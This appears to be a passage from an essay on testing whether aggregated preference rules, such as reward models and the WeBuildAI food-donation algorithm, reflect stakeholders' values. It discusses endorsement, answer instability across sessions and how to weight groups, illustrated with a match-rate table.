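People can also judge the rule itself. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, an American nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. An algorithm had to recommend which organisation should receive each donation. Sending food to a nearby organisation saves volunteers time, but a more distant one may need it more.

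Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the algorithm should choose. For every new donation, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation. The staff who made the final decision received the recommendation with an explanation. Lee and colleagues then studied how the participants reacted.

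Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and thought it fair. Lee and colleagues also tested it on past donations, where it distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. The participants' approval is evidence about whether they found the procedure acceptable, while the test shows that the algorithm produced something they had said they cared about.

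Asking stakeholders whether they endorse a rule can reveal problems that no metric covers, because they can object to the choice of criteria. It also fits the procedural view of legitimacy better than the other tests, since it gives stakeholders a chance to reject the rule. Building the models also helped the nonprofit find inconsistencies in its managers' decisions.

People may approve of an algorithm because they helped build it or because the researchers listened to them. If 80% of people endorse one rule and 78% endorse a rival explained equally well, the 80% is weak evidence that the first rule reflects their values. A fairer test would show people several rules without revealing which one they helped make, and would include people who took no part in the design.

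Lee and colleagues found that how researchers build a participant's model may influence the beliefs it records. Kitch and Shah list WeBuildAI among the projects that assume linear preferences, so its models might not capture a firm limit such as "never ask a volunteer to drive for more than half an hour".

Stakeholders need to see cases in which the rule decided against them, because people can accept a rule in the abstract and still object to its results. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for groups choosing which projects to fund. Each participant gets a share of a virtual budget and afterwards receives a "voting receipt" that shows how the algorithm spent it. An AI developer could similarly show users cases where the reward model's choice differed from their own, then ask whether they still accept the rule.

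### When people change their answers

These tests rely on what people say or do, and people don't always answer the same way twice. Across their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time. Models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions also made significantly different predictions. A critic could object that the tests compare a stable aggregate with unstable responses.

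Some of this instability is harmless. Participants hardly ever changed their answers to the uncontroversial pairs, and they changed more often on pairs they found difficult. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals, not group totals, and individual changes can partly cancel out in a total. If 1,000 people answered a controversial pair again and changed their answers independently of one another, the share choosing each patient would usually move by only one or two percentage points. But in a group of 82 people split 53% to 47%, the same tendency to change would reverse the majority in about one session in five.

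Because people's answers are unstable, a model's match rate should also be compared with how often people agree with themselves. The results for controversial pairs imply that two answers from the same person agree only about 80% of the time. A personalised model that matched people 80% of the time on such pairs would therefore predict their answers about as well as their own previous answers do.

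Asking people the same question several times gives a more reliable standard for checking the aggregate. If someone gives their usual answer 87% of the time, the majority of three separate answers matches it about 95% of the time. Some people's own answers will be almost evenly split, and the developer should record those people as undecided.

Repeating questions can also help distinguish wavering from a real change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used kidney choices in up to five sessions, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions, they are probably wavering. If they are consistent within each session but differ between sessions, they may have reconsidered. In that case, averaging all their answers would mix their old view with their current one, so the latest answers deserve more weight.

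The main drawback is the burden on participants. That study analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, but only 132 completed all five. The people who stay may have more free time or stronger opinions than those who leave. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people tire of repeated consultation when nothing comes of it. A developer can limit the burden by repeating only the difficult cases and showing participants what changed as a result.

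### Whose verdicts count

A deeper objection is that these tests repeat the original problem. Whoever designs a test has to choose whom to ask and how much each person's answer counts, so the test needs its own aggregation rule. The pooled match rate of 80% was an average that weighted everyone equally, and someone could ask for evidence that equal weights were right.

Bachmann and colleagues accept that some stakeholders may deserve more weight than others. They propose deciding the weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. But someone still has to choose the council's members and its voting rule. For AI systems built from many people's contributions, *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility of weighting decisions by how much each person contributed. That could favour people with the time and resources to contribute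 over those the system affects most.

The objection shows that no test is free of value judgments, but it doesn't make the tests circular, because they collect new evidence from stakeholders. Reporting each group's results separately also postpones the choice of weights, and sometimes makes it unnecessary. Suppose a developer compares the aggregate from the start of this section with two alternatives:

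| Score | Match rate for the larger group (90% of people) | Match rate for the smaller group (10%) | Pooled match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Older | 82% | 30% | 76.8% |
| Revised | 80% | 60% | 78% |

The current score matches both groups better than the older one does, so its combined match rate is higher whatever positive weights the developer gives the groups. The separate match rates still depend on how someone defined the groups and chose the cases, and each is still an average within its group. But people who dispute those choices can propose other groups and cases, and the developer can run the comparison again.

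Choosing between the current and revised scores requires deciding how much weight each group gets. The current score has the higher pooled match rate when everyone counts equally, but the revised score has the higher rate if the smaller group gets more than a sixth of the total weight. More data about match rates can't determine whether it should get that much. That depends on how much a wrong verdict harms each group, which the developer can investigate, and on how to balance those harms, which the two groups may reasonably dispute. If the developer publishes only the pooled figures of 80% and 78%, the smaller group won't learn that the choice depends on how the groups are weighted.
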